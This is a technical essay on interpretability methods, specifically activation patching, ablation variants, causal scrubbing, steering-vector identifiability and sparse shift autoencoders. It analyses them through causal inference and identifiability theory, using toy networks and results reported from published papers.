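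However, knowing the values does not let her control the carry independently from outside the network. Changing 17 + 25 to 17 + 22 removes the carry, but it also changes the ones digit of the answer from 2 to 9. Any sum with ones digits 7 and 5 has a carry. To change only the carry, she has to intervene on the network's activations, and she doesn't know which change would do that.

### Does a patch answer a counterfactual question?

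The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes them as seeing, doing and imagining. Associational questions are about whether two things vary together. Interventional questions are about what happens, usually on average, when someone changes one of them. Counterfactual questions are about how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different.

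Evidence from one rung does not generally settle questions on the next. Suppose half the patients in a drug trial recover, both in the group that takes the drug and in the group that doesn't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and keep everyone else from recovering. The trial gives the same averages either way. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and stayed ill in the second.

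Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the interventional rung. In their account, a patch on a set of components S shows that changing S is enough to shift the output, on average over some prompts. Papers then often describe S as *the* mechanism for the behaviour. That implies that S was necessary, so that for a given input x₀ the output would have been different without it:

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

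Joshi and colleagues classify this as a counterfactual claim. They argue that it requires a structural model specifying what stays fixed, and that interventional evidence alone does not support it.

Anyone with the network's weights can check this inequality by running x₀ twice, once normally and once with S set to zero. The drug trial leaves the counterfactual open because patients differ in ways that nobody has measured, but a deterministic network has no such hidden differences because its input and weights determine everything it computes. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on the ladder, states that computing counterfactuals requires the structural equations or knowledge of their properties. A researcher who intervenes on activations has all of these equations.

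Language models usually generate text by drawing each word at random. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) rewrites this draw as a structural equation. The model adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and picks the word with the highest total, which gives every word its usual probability. Given an existing text, an algorithm infers noise that would have produced it, then reuses that noise in the altered model to generate a version that model might have written. Other versions are possible, because many noise values fit the same words, and a different sampling rule with the same probabilities could pair the original with a different version. Researchers who generate the original text themselves can save the noise instead of inferring it.

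The researcher still has to specify what stays fixed, as Joshi and colleagues insist. She can let all later layers respond to the patch, which gives the total effect, or count only what the component contributes directly to the logits, which gives the direct effect. These are different quantities, so both can be correct even when they differ. In Chinchilla, the two nodes with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for the difference.

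The objection therefore holds for activations but not for high-level variables. For the input z = (1, 0), where h = (1, 1), we can ask what the network would have output if z₁ had been 0. The correct map translates this change into h = (0, 0). A researcher who believes that h₂ holds z₁ would instead set h₂ to −1 and get h = (1, −1). If the network outputs z₂, the correct translation gives 0 and the mistaken one gives 1. She can compute both outputs exactly, but only the first answers the question. If the network outputs z₁, both translations give 0, so this test would not reveal her mistake.

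Joshi and colleagues are therefore right about claims such as "without the carry, the network would have answered 32", because the structural equations relating the carry to the rest of the network are still a hypothesis. They accept that a counterfactual about activations can hold for a single run, and they leave open the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in language models.

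### The cholesterol problem

The difficulty is older than interpretability research. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Spirtes and Scheines use the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it. In their invented figures, total cholesterol is medium if one kind is high and the other low. The probability of heart disease is then 0.1 if HDL is the high one and 0.8 if LDL is.

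The instruction "set total cholesterol to medium" therefore has no single effect. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, because the variable's value doesn't determine the values of its underlying causes. Their figures imply that 48% of the whole population has heart disease, so a drug that brings everyone to medium could lower the rate to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on which kind of cholesterol it acts on. Observational data don't help, since 61% of people with medium cholesterol who take no drug have heart disease. A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem either, because testing one drug wouldn't show that another with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on the disease.

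They also describe a case where the probability of heart disease is 0.3 for both ways of having medium cholesterol. Setting cholesterol to medium would then have a determinate effect on heart disease, however it was done, but its effect on other outcomes might still be ambiguous. In their example, another disease depends only on HDL, with a probability of 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high, so the effect on that disease would depend on how the medium level was produced.

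In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) propose a method for detecting an ambiguous variable without knowing what it is made of. The method, which is related to the classical theorem about non-Gaussian latent variables, splits the data into independent random shocks. An ordinary variable has its own shock, while total cholesterol varies only because of shocks to HDL and LDL. Suppose that one disease depends on HDL, another on LDL, and the data include total cholesterol but neither of its components. The diseases are independent, but they become dependent among people with the same total. Standard search algorithms then wrongly infer that both diseases cause cholesterol. Casini and colleagues prove that this pattern, together with the missing shock, is enough to show that the variable is ill-defined.

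In a network without noise, every activation is an exact function of the input and has no shock of its own, so the missing shock is no longer informative. But a researcher can choose how to produce a given value, which isn't possible in the cholesterol trial. The sums 30 + 47 and 21 + 13 both have no carry, but they usually give different activations. She can patch the supposed carry from each of them into 17 + 25. If one patch changes the answer to 32 and the other leaves it at 42, then "set the carry to 0" is ambiguous for that choice of activations, and she hasn't isolated the carry.

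## Which kinds of intervention are the common ablations?

To ablate an activation, a researcher overwrites it with a value meant to remove its information. The common ablations differ only in how the researcher chooses that value. Assuming that the activation is itself one of the high-level variables would leave nothing to identify, but it lets us classify each ablation easily and see which premises of the theorems it could meet at best.

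### If the activation were the variable

Here $h_i(x)$ is the activation on the base input x, and x′ is another input drawn at random from the same distribution. The table includes steering, which isn't an ablation. Steering a language model means adding a vector v to its activations to change how it behaves.

| Operation | New value of the activation | Class of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | hard, constant |
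| Mean ablation | the average of $h_i$ over a dataset | hard, constant |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that harms performance least | hard, constant |
| Resample ablation | $h_i(x')$ | hard, randomised |
| Gaussian noise | $h_i(x)$ plus a random number | soft |
| Steering | $h_i(x) + v_i$ | shift |
| Causal scrubbing | $h_i(x'')$, where x″ is a random input that agrees with x on a hypothesised variable | soft |

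Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make a distinction similar to the one between hard and soft interventions. They call an ablation total if the new value is statistically independent of the input, and partial if it may depend on the input. An ordinary patch is total if the researcher draws the source at random, and partial if she matches each source to its base, for instance by changing only the names in a sentence.

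*Constants.* Of the theorems above, only those of Ahuja and colleagues allow constants, so the others don't cover zero, mean or optimal ablation.

When an ablation replaces an activation with a constant, the value it gives the underlying variable also depends on how the network encodes that variable. Suppose the network stores z + 5 instead of z, and the next layer subtracts the 5. The network still computes the same function, but zero ablation now sets z to −5. Mean ablation has the same effect under this change and any other linear recoding, but not under a nonlinear one. For example, if z is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, mean ablation sets z to 1 when the network stores z, but to about 1.44 when it stores z cubed, because the mean of the stored values is then 3. Resampling, like any other swap between runs, gives the same result under every invertible recoding.

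*Resampling* gives a variable a random value that is independent of its parents, as most of the theorems for hard interventions require. But the value comes from the variable's usual distribution. If the variable has no parents, the intervention leaves its distribution unchanged, so the log-ratio of the densities is zero everywhere and an analyst with unpaired samples couldn't detect the intervention. The general theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues also requires two different hard interventions on each variable, and resampling from one dataset provides only one. For the other, the analyst would have to resample from a second dataset in which the variable is distributed differently.

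*Noise.* Causal tracing, as Meng and colleagues originally published it in 2022, corrupts activations with Gaussian noise and then restores some of them to see which bring the answer back. The noisy activations still depend on the input. If an activation takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, rounding to the nearest whole number recovers the original almost every time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* likewise criticizes using the same amount of noise everywhere, because the noise may have no effect on activations that are much larger than it is.

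Steering shifts activations by a vector v, and in the linear Gaussian models of Buchholz and colleagues, shifts leave the causal graph undetermined. Steering also tends to violate the assumption that each intervention has a single target, since v usually has non-zero entries for many activations.

### When the activation mixes two variables

The layer from the earlier example stores $h = (z_1 + z_2,\ z_1 - z_2)$, where the two variables are 0 or 1 and all four combinations are equally likely. The first activation, $h_1$, is therefore 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its mean is 1. We apply four of the operations to $h_1$ on the base input z = (1, 0), for which h = (1, 1).

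- Zero ablation gives (0, 1), which decodes to (0.5, −0.5).
- Mean ablation writes a 1 where there was already a 1, so nothing changes.
- Steering by 1 gives (2, 1), which decodes to (1.5, 0.5).
- Resample ablation gives one of these three results, with probability 1/4 for the first, 1/2 for no change and 1/4 for the last.

The same operation can do something quite different on another input. This table shows the decoded variables for all four bases.

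| z before | $h_1$ set to 0 | $h_1$ set to its mean | 1 added to $h_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

Zero ablation has no effect on the first base input and produces half-values on the next two. On the last, it changes both variables from 1 to 0, as a real change of input would. Mean ablation affects only the inputs on which the variables agree.

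For any constant c, setting $h_1$ to c gives

$$z_1' = \frac{c + z_1 - z_2}{2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{c - z_1 + z_2}{2}$$

This is a hard intervention on the activation, but not on either variable. A hard intervention on $z_1$ would make it independent of the input, but the new $z_1$ still depends on the old values of both variables. Only the sum is independent of the input, since the new values always add up to c. If the high-level model had a variable for the sum, this would be a hard intervention on that variable. Resampling replaces c with a random number, and it isn't a hard intervention on either variable for the same reason.

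Steering is still a shift in this example, though with two targets instead of one, because adding 1 to $h_1$ always adds 0.5 to each variable. This depends on the linear encoding. If an activation stored the cube of a variable, adding 1 to the activation would raise the variable by 1 if it started at 0, but by only about 0.26 if it started at 1.

Even if a researcher knows whether an operation on activations is hard, soft or a shift, she therefore needs the alignment map to determine which theorem applies to the variables.

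### Resampling under a hypothesis

Causal scrubbing starts from a proposed alignment. The researcher writes down a small graph of what she thinks the network computes and pairs each of its nodes with a part of the network. If she is right, two inputs that agree on a node's value should be interchangeable for the paired part. The algorithm works backwards from the output, and at each step it

1. replaces every part that has a paired node with its activation on a random input that has the same value for that node,
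2. replaces every part that she considers unimportant with its activation on any random input, and
3. repeats this for whatever feeds into the important parts.

If the network performs as well as before, the hypothesis passes. Redwood Research tested a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that checks whether parentheses balance. One claim was that a particular attention head checks whether the nesting depth ever falls below zero. Under that claim, the algorithm may swap the head's output between any two strings that have the same result on this check, even if they differ in every other way.

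Suppose the network above outputs $z_1$, and a researcher believes that $h_1$ represents $z_1$ and that $h_2$ doesn't matter. For a base with $z_1 = 1$, the algorithm draws $h_1$ from the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), which gives 1 or 2, and draws $h_2$ from all four inputs. The output, $(h_1 + h_2)/2$, equals 1 only if $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 1$, which has probability 1/8, or $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 0$, which has probability 1/4. The network therefore gives the right answer in 3/8 of the runs, and the same holds when $z_1 = 0$, so she should reject the hypothesis. If she first rewrites the layer in the coordinates $(h_1 + h_2)/2$ and $(h_1 - h_2)/2$ and pairs $z_1$ with the first, the output is right every time. Redwood Research allows such rewriting, but she has to supply the coordinates because the algorithm only checks an alignment and doesn't search for one.

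This makes scrubbing almost the reverse of the interventions in the theorems, because it holds the hypothesised variable fixed and randomises everything else. It is an unusual soft intervention, since it keeps one chosen dependence and removes the rest. A pass is evidence that the part and its node sort the inputs into the same groups, but not about how the activations encode each group's value, so it establishes less than the hypothesis claims. Redwood Research considers this enough for a meaningful test, but not enough to rule out every wrong hypothesis.

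### The constant that does least harm

Redwood Research objects to zero and mean ablation because they change the distribution of a component's activations as well as the link between those activations and the input. A component may matter only because it supplies values in a certain range. Resampling keeps that range but breaks the link, so it tests whether the component holds information relevant to the task.

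Li and Janson criticize resampling too. They distinguish two ways a new value can harm performance. Deletion removes the information the old value carried about the input. Spoofing adds false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives contradictory signals. Resampling can cause spoofing because the new activation comes from a real input, but usually not the one the network is processing.

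Their remedy is to search for the constant that does least harm,

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\ \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, h_i = a),\ M(x)\big)$$

where M(x) is the network's normal output, M(x; h_i = a) its output with the activation set to a, and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of the difference. In practice they start at the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. *MIB*, which includes the method among its ways of finding circuits, also starts at the mean and allows up to 1,000 steps.

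No total ablation can have a lower loss than the best constant. If a replacement is random but independent of the input, its expected loss is the average of the losses for the constants it might write, which can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. In the two-variable network with output $z_1$ and squared error, setting $h_1$ to 0, 1 or 2 gives losses of 0.375, 0.125 and 0.375. Resampling writes these values with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its loss is 0.25. The best constant is 1, which is also the mean. If the network instead output the square of $h_1$, the best constant would be about 1.22, although the mean of $h_1$ would still be 1.

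Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, using the task of completing a sentence with the recipient's name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. All four methods remove all of the component's information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the entire excess over optimal ablation to spoofing. They also compared each method's ranking of components by importance with a ranking from matched patches, in which other names replaced those in the sentence. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. Some spoofing may remain even under optimal ablation, since every value a component can take might convey some information to the later layers.

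Resampling is useful for testing whether a component's information matters, and optimal ablation for measuring how much performance depends on the component. Neither is designed to identify which variable the component holds. Optimal ablation is particularly unsuitable for that purpose because the evidence is in how later layers respond, and the method picks the constant to which they respond least.

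### Steering vectors with the same effect

Steering is a simple example of the identification problem. If adding a vector v to a layer makes a model's output more formal, the problem is to determine whether v is the direction that represents formality.

In the two-variable network with output $z_1$, adding a vector to h raises the output by 1 whenever the vector's entries sum to 2. Of these vectors, (1, 1) leaves $z_2$ unchanged, (2, 0) raises it by 1 and (0, 2) lowers it by 1. Someone who sees only the output can't distinguish them, because they differ only along (1, −1), a direction that changes $z_2$ but not the output.

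Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this argument. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each activation. For small changes, adding v changes the logits by Jv. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some other vector $v_0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and v and $v + v_0$ steer the model identically, as does v plus any multiple of $v_0$. Infinitely many steering vectors therefore fit the same behaviour.

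Venkatesh and Kurapath state three assumptions: the network's functions are smooth almost everywhere, the prompts are varied enough for different values of the trait to produce different activations, and J isn't zero. These don't guarantee that a suitable $v_0$ exists. A typical model has about 50,000 logits and 4,000 activations per layer, so J could in principle respond to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice it responds to few, citing an effective rank of 57 out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B. But effective rank leaves out directions with a weak influence as well as those with none. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so $v_0$ has to lie in a direction that the later layers ignore on all of them. The proof also replaces the network with a linear approximation, so it doesn't show that large additions are equivalent.

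Venkatesh and Kurapath's second argument doesn't need a $v_0$. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix A and undo this in the next layer's weights, Av has the effect that v had before. But this requires changing the weights, and they accept that nobody can exploit it in a finished model. It describes the same intervention in new coordinates, so it adds no uncertainty about the network being studied.

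Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. They computed steering vectors for formality, politeness and humour from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts each, added a random direction at right angles to the vector, and generated text for 100 other prompts. The average scores with and without the random direction differed by only about 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama. But the random direction alone scored between 96% and 101% as high as the steering vector. If the later layers ignored that direction, adding it alone should have left the text unsteered. A likelier explanation is that the scores, which relied on marker words and features such as sentence length, were barely sensitive to the steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath had also expected the scores with and without the random direction to correlate strongly, but the correlations were 0.41 at most.

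They also suggest that the random direction may change the logits about as much as the steering vector does, but without consistently increasing or decreasing the trait. If so, the two vectors aren't equivalent, and a more sensitive measurement would distinguish them.

The ICLR version, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, lists four kinds of assumption that can restore identifiability: statistical independence, sparsity, validation in several environments, and consistency across layers. Assuming independence makes the classical theorem on non-Gaussian latent variables relevant, and using several environments makes the theorems on interventions relevant. New environments help only if the model's output responds to different directions in them, since Venkatesh and Kurapath show that adding prompts doesn't reduce the ambiguity if the output ignores the same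 directions in all of them. They leave a thorough test of the four conditions to future work and expect each to have a drawback. For example, requiring sparsity may weaken the steering if the true factors aren't sparse.

Better pairs of prompts would also narrow the choice, but Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* that pairs differing in a single concept are hard to obtain.

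### Sufficient when patched, unnecessary when ablated

Patching a component can reverse a network's decision while ablating it makes no difference. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives when this happens in an idealised network whose components each add a term to a score:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_i \beta_i\, \ell_i(x)$$

Here $\ell_i(x)$ is the level of component i on input x, $\beta_i$ is its fixed weight and b is a constant. The network answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. Patching component i changes the score by $\beta_i\,(\ell_i(x_s) - \ell_i(x_b))$. Ablation deletes the term and changes the score by $-\beta_i\,\ell_i(x_b)$. The patching effect depends on the difference between the component's levels on the two inputs, while the ablation effect depends only on its level on the base input, so neither effect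 bounds the other.

Suppose there are three components, each with weight 1, and b is 0.5. Each component has level −0.5 on the base and 1 on the source, so the scores are −1 and 3.5. Patching any one component raises the base score by 1.5, to 0.5, which reverses the decision. Ablating any one raises it by only 0.5, to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged, but ablating all three raises it to 0.5 and reverses the decision. A researcher who only patched would call each component sufficient, while one who only ablated single components would call each dispensable.

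Khemais ablates by editing weights, but proves that for a single component this has the same effect as overwriting its activation, so in any given run both are hard interventions that set the activation to a constant. Writing the value c changes the score by $\beta_i\,(c - \ell_i(x_b))$, where c is the source's level for a patch and 0 for a zero ablation. Mean ablation fits the same formula, with c equal to the average of the two levels, 0.25. The score then rises only to −0.25, so the decision also stays the same.

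Earlier research explained such disagreements by self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated component. Khemais's network has no repair mechanism, and he attributes the result to redundancy among the components. But the disagreement can also occur without redundancy. With a single component at the same levels and b = −0.5, the scores are −1 on the base and 0.5 on the source. Patching reverses the decision, but ablation gives −0.5 and leaves it unchanged. For the two interventions to disagree, it is enough that the base's level is closer to zero than to the source's level.

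Khemais also trained small transformers to look up values in a list of key–value pairs. A marker indicated whether the next token was the key itself or a substitute that the network had to translate back. In one network, patching the output of a first-layer MLP changed the answer in 85% of cases. Ablating the weights that produce that output left 57% of answers correct on the affected type of question. In nearly all the wrong answers, the network had looked up the substitute itself instead of translating it, so the ablation had damaged the translation but not the lookup. The 57% alone would therefore have understated the MLP's contribution.

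In the idealised model, deleting one term leaves the others unchanged. In a real transformer, an MLP takes as input the output of the attention heads in its layer, so ablating a head can also change what the MLP computes. In another of the trained networks, ablating one attention head made the network translate keys that needed no translation on 93% of the test inputs with such keys. When Khemais also ablated the MLP in the same layer, the network made the opposite mistake instead, reading 98% of the substitutes literally.

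## Do interchange interventions supply paired data?

The theorems discussed so far compare separate samples, because the analyst never sees the same case both before and after an intervention. Other theorems in causal representation learning assume that she does, and their conclusions are often stronger. An interchange intervention always involves two inputs and two runs of the base input, so it seems to provide such pairs automatically.

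### What a pair adds

In the earlier example of two Gaussian variables with $x = (z_1 + z_2,\ z_1 - z_2)$, the analyst found $z_1$ from unpaired samples by comparing covariance matrices. If she instead sees a single case before and after $z_1$ rises by 3, while $z_2$ stays the same, the difference between the two observations is (3, 3). The starting values don't matter because the unchanged $z_2$ cancels. A pair in which only $z_2$ changes gives a multiple of (1, −1). With these two directions she can work out both variables from the data, up to scale and a constant, without assuming anything about their distributions.

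The cancellation depends on linear mixing. If an observation were the product $z_1 z_2$, raising $z_1$ by 3 would change it by $3z_2$, so the difference would still depend on the variable that didn't change. Theorems for nonlinear mixing therefore use the fact that some latent variables have exactly the same value in both views. Instead of subtracting the views, we look for coordinates that agree across each pair.

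If $z_1$ causes $w$, intervening on $z_1$ usually changes $w$ as well. Only variables that aren't downstream of the intervention's target keep their values.

Paired data, which show the same case before and after an intervention, are rare outside computers. Von Kügelgen and colleagues work with separate environments partly because paired data are harder to obtain.

### Four theorems about pairs

In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello and colleagues (2020) study pairs of images in which the second image keeps the first's values for some factors, such as an object's shape, and gets new values for the rest. The analyst doesn't know which factors a pair shares, or how many. She wants to learn a representation with a separate coordinate for each factor, which is impossible from single images without further assumptions. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering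 Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), describes such a pair as the result of an intervention on a random subset of the factors. The factors are independent of each other, so there is no causal graph to find.

In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), von Kügelgen and colleagues allow latent variables to cause one another. They treat an altered copy of an image as the outcome of a soft intervention that may target several latent variables at once. The analyst can then recover the variables that are neither targets nor downstream of a target, but only up to an invertible function of the whole block, so she can't separate the variables within it.

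*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs to identify the individual variables and the graph, up to the variables' order and scale. Each pair consists of a case before and after an intervention with an unknown target. The graph can be any acyclic graph, but the data must include randomised hard interventions on each variable individually. With unpaired samples and equally general mechanisms, von Kügelgen and colleagues needed two such interventions on each variable.

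In *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (2022), by Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, each pair comes from a perturbation that changes a single latent variable. The main theorem uses as many perturbations as latent variables. The linear case shows why this is enough. Let L be the matrix that maps the true variables to the learned coordinates. Changing only $z_i$ moves the learned coordinates along column i of L. If every perturbation changes just one learned coordinate, each column of L has one non-zero entry, so L, if invertible, can only reorder and rescale the true variables.

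An analyst who doesn't know how many variables each perturbation changes can guess that it changes a block of p variables. If p is 2, the two variables in a block can remain mixed under the linear argument. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio also propose testing this guess by training on some perturbations and checking that at most p coordinates change under others.

### The invariance principle

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that theorems for paired and unpaired data both rely on the analyst knowing that some property of certain latent variables is the same across observations. This property is the variables' values in paired data and can be their distribution in data from separate environments, since an intervention doesn't change the distribution of anything that isn't downstream of its target. Yao and colleagues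 present 30 existing results as special cases, but exclude a family of proofs based on non-linear independent component analysis.

The theorem requires the learned coordinates to agree across observations in the specified sense and to keep all the information about the shared variables. The second requirement rules out an encoder that always outputs 0, which would agree perfectly. The theorem also assumes that any function that depends on an unshared variable would break the agreement. Under these conditions, the analyst recovers the shared variables as a block, up to an invertible function. If she can isolate each variable as its own block, she recovers each one separately.

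This way, she recovers only the shared variables, which stayed the same. Yao and colleagues prove that the variables that changed generally remain unidentified. These may be identifiable if they are independent of the shared ones and the encoder keeps all the information in the data.

One of their experiments shows that the sameness needn't come from a real intervention. In a chain where $z_1$ causes $z_2$ and $z_2$ causes $z_3$, they replaced $z_2$ with a value from a new distribution but let $z_3$ follow the old $z_2$. They call this a "nintervention" because it makes no causal sense for $z_3$ not to respond to a change in its own cause. The change doesn't affect the distribution of $z_1$ and $z_3$, and an encoder trained to match distributions recovered both, with R² values of 0.86 and 0.87, against 0.07 for $z_2$. Yao and colleagues accept that finding the graph, unlike recovering the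 variables, usually takes explicitly causal assumptions.

Two prompts can be informative as a pair even if neither is an intervention on the other. For example, a researcher could pair sums that share a carry and little else, such as 17 + 25 and 38 + 46. If a function of the activations has the same value for any two sums with equal carries, it depends only on the carry. But she already knows the carry for every sum, so she could have trained a classifier to read it from the activations. To change only the carry, she also needs to know how the activations change with it.

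### The natural pair and the patched pair

An interchange intervention involves two pairs. The *natural pair* is the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ from ordinary runs on the base and source inputs, which differ because the inputs differ. The *patched pair* is the base run without the patch and the same run after the researcher has overwritten some of its activations.

The natural pair resembles the data in the theorems. The same function turns both inputs into activations, just as one mixing function produces both images of a pair, and any high-level variable with the same value on both inputs is a shared factor. The researcher can make as many such pairs as she likes without patching anything.

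The patched pair looks even closer to Brehmer's setting, because it shows the same case before and after an intervention. But Brehmer's theorem assumes that each intervention acts on one latent variable, and a patch does this only if the researcher has chosen the right coordinates. In the two-variable network, no single-activation patch did this, and half of them produced off-support activations, which don't count as a second view under the theorem.

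The patched pair does limit how the later layers can use the variables, because under a candidate alignment map, the network's output after the swap must match the high-level model's prediction. The theorems about pairs contain no such condition, since the analyst in them has nothing downstream to observe. Natural pairs instead limit how the activations can encode the variables.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

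Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) apply the theory of pairs to language models, using only natural pairs, in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, a retitled version of their paper on steering. An ordinary sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations in new coordinates, few of which are non-zero at a time. A sparse shift autoencoder does the same to the difference between two activations, $\delta_h = h_s - h_b$.

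They assume that the activations encode concepts linearly, so $h = Az$ for some matrix A, where z lists the values of all the concepts. Subtracting gives $\delta_h = A\,\delta_z$, and every concept that the two texts share drops out. For instance, the phrases "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" agree on shape and object, so the difference contains only three concepts out of five. The autoencoder consists of an encoder r, which turns $\delta_h$ into estimated concept changes, and a decoder q, which turns them back. Both are linear apart from added constants. Training solves

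$$\min_{r,\,q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\delta_h - q(r(\delta_h))\big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\big\|r(\delta_h)\big\|_0 \le \beta$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts non-zero entries. In words, the autoencoder must rebuild each difference as well as it can, using at most β changed concepts per pair on average. Because the count has no useful gradient, the actual training limits the sum of absolute values instead.

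Without the limit, the analyst can recover the concept changes up to an invertible linear map under two further assumptions. The directions of all the concepts that ever change must be linearly independent, and the changes must cover every dimension. There can be any number of concepts that never change within a pair.

The limit β then removes the remaining ambiguity. Suppose there are two concepts, and a third of the pairs change only the first, a third only the second, and a third both. The true coordinates have $(1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3$ non-zero entries on average, so β is set to 4/3. If the analyst replaces the second coordinate with the difference between the two changes, she gets two non-zero entries when only the first concept changes, one when only the second does, and two when both do. The average rises to 5/3, which exceeds the limit. In general, the theorem guarantees that if β equals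 the true average number of changes, every solution matches the true concept changes up to order and scale. Each column of the decoder is then a steering vector for one concept.

The theorem requires the pairs to be diverse in two ways. For any concept k, the pairs that leave k unchanged must together change every other concept. And when a set of concepts changes, the sizes of the changes must follow a continuous distribution, so that a combination of them cancels only by rare coincidence.

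Both conditions matter in the example. If the two concepts always change together, by independent amounts, any pair of mixed coordinates has two non-zero entries on almost every pair of texts, as the true coordinates do. The analyst then can't use sparsity to tell them apart, and the linear map remains unknown. If the two concepts always change in the same proportion, the differences lie along one line and she recovers a single blended direction. Joshi and colleagues describe this case in their position paper, using sentiment and topic. Continuity matters because the wrong coordinate above was the difference of the two changes. If both concepts always rose by exactly 1 when they changed together, that difference would be 0, the average number of non-zero entries in the wrong description would fall to 4/3, and the two descriptions would be equally sparse.

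### What the experiments test

The method was tested on artificial data with 3, 4 and 10 known concepts, of which up to 2, 3 and 7, respectively, changed in each pair. Its mean correlations with the true changes were at least 0.99, compared with 0.87, 0.84 and 0.77 for a plain affine autoencoder. These data satisfy the assumptions by construction, so the results show that the algorithm finds the solution the theorem guarantees.

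Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested their method on real activations from the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They compared it with GemmaScope, a set of ready-made sparse autoencoders trained on much more text, and with linear probes, which are trained on the concept labels. The table gives mean correlations with the labels, out of 100.

| Pairs differ in | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
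|---|---|---|---|
| language (English or French) | 91 | 86 | 88 |
| gender | 90 | 85 | 87 |
| gender, language or both | 89 | 84 | 86 |
| one of two language changes (French or German) | 90 | 58 | 77 |
| truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 76 | 74 | 78 |
| sycophancy | 71 | 63 | 100 |
| refusal | 62 | 61 | 90 |
| biographies (Bias in Bios) | 82 | 74 | 97 |

The method's advantage is clearest in the fourth row, where the two changes are correlated. The third and fourth rows are the best tests of the theorem, because the datasets in the first two rows and TruthfulQA each vary only one concept, which leaves nothing to separate. On sycophancy and refusal, the probes did far better, so the labels could be read from the activations, but the autoencoder didn't isolate them. With Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the method scored 43 on sycophancy, below the 49 of a ready-made autoencoder.

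The theorem also assumes exactly one coordinate for each varying concept, but the experiments with language models used as many coordinates as there were activations, since nobody knows how many concepts vary in ordinary text. In a separate comparison on five datasets, scores were between 93 and 99 with one coordinate per varying concept and between 69 and 76 with more. Extra coordinates improved steering even as they lowered the correlations, so a higher correlation doesn't always mean a more useful vector.

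To test transfer, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues used words for occupations to learn a vector that changes English to French, then applied it to words for household objects. It predicted the French activations better than vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders did. They describe the evidence as preliminary and don't claim that their method is better in general.

### Do pairs of prompts meet the assumptions?

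Researchers who use patching often try to write minimal pairs, two prompts that differ in a single concept, but this is hard to do. "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" differ in landmark, city and country. The words in the gender experiment include "manager" and "manageress", which also differ in how common they are. The printed examples of pairs that should differ only in language include "headmaster" and "headmistress", which differ in gender.

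The autoencoder's theorem allows pairs that change several concepts at once, even if no concept ever changes alone, as long as different pairs change different sets of concepts. But an unnoticed concept is still a problem if it changes whenever the intended one does. For example, if the feminine word in every pair were also the rarer one, no analysis of these pairs could separate gender from rarity.

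Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggest that researchers can draw any two texts from a dataset instead of writing pairs. This gives more variety but makes another assumption harder to satisfy. With random pairs, the directions of all concepts that vary anywhere in the dataset must be linearly independent. A layer can't have more independent directions than it has activations, and Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues expect language models to encode far more concepts than that.

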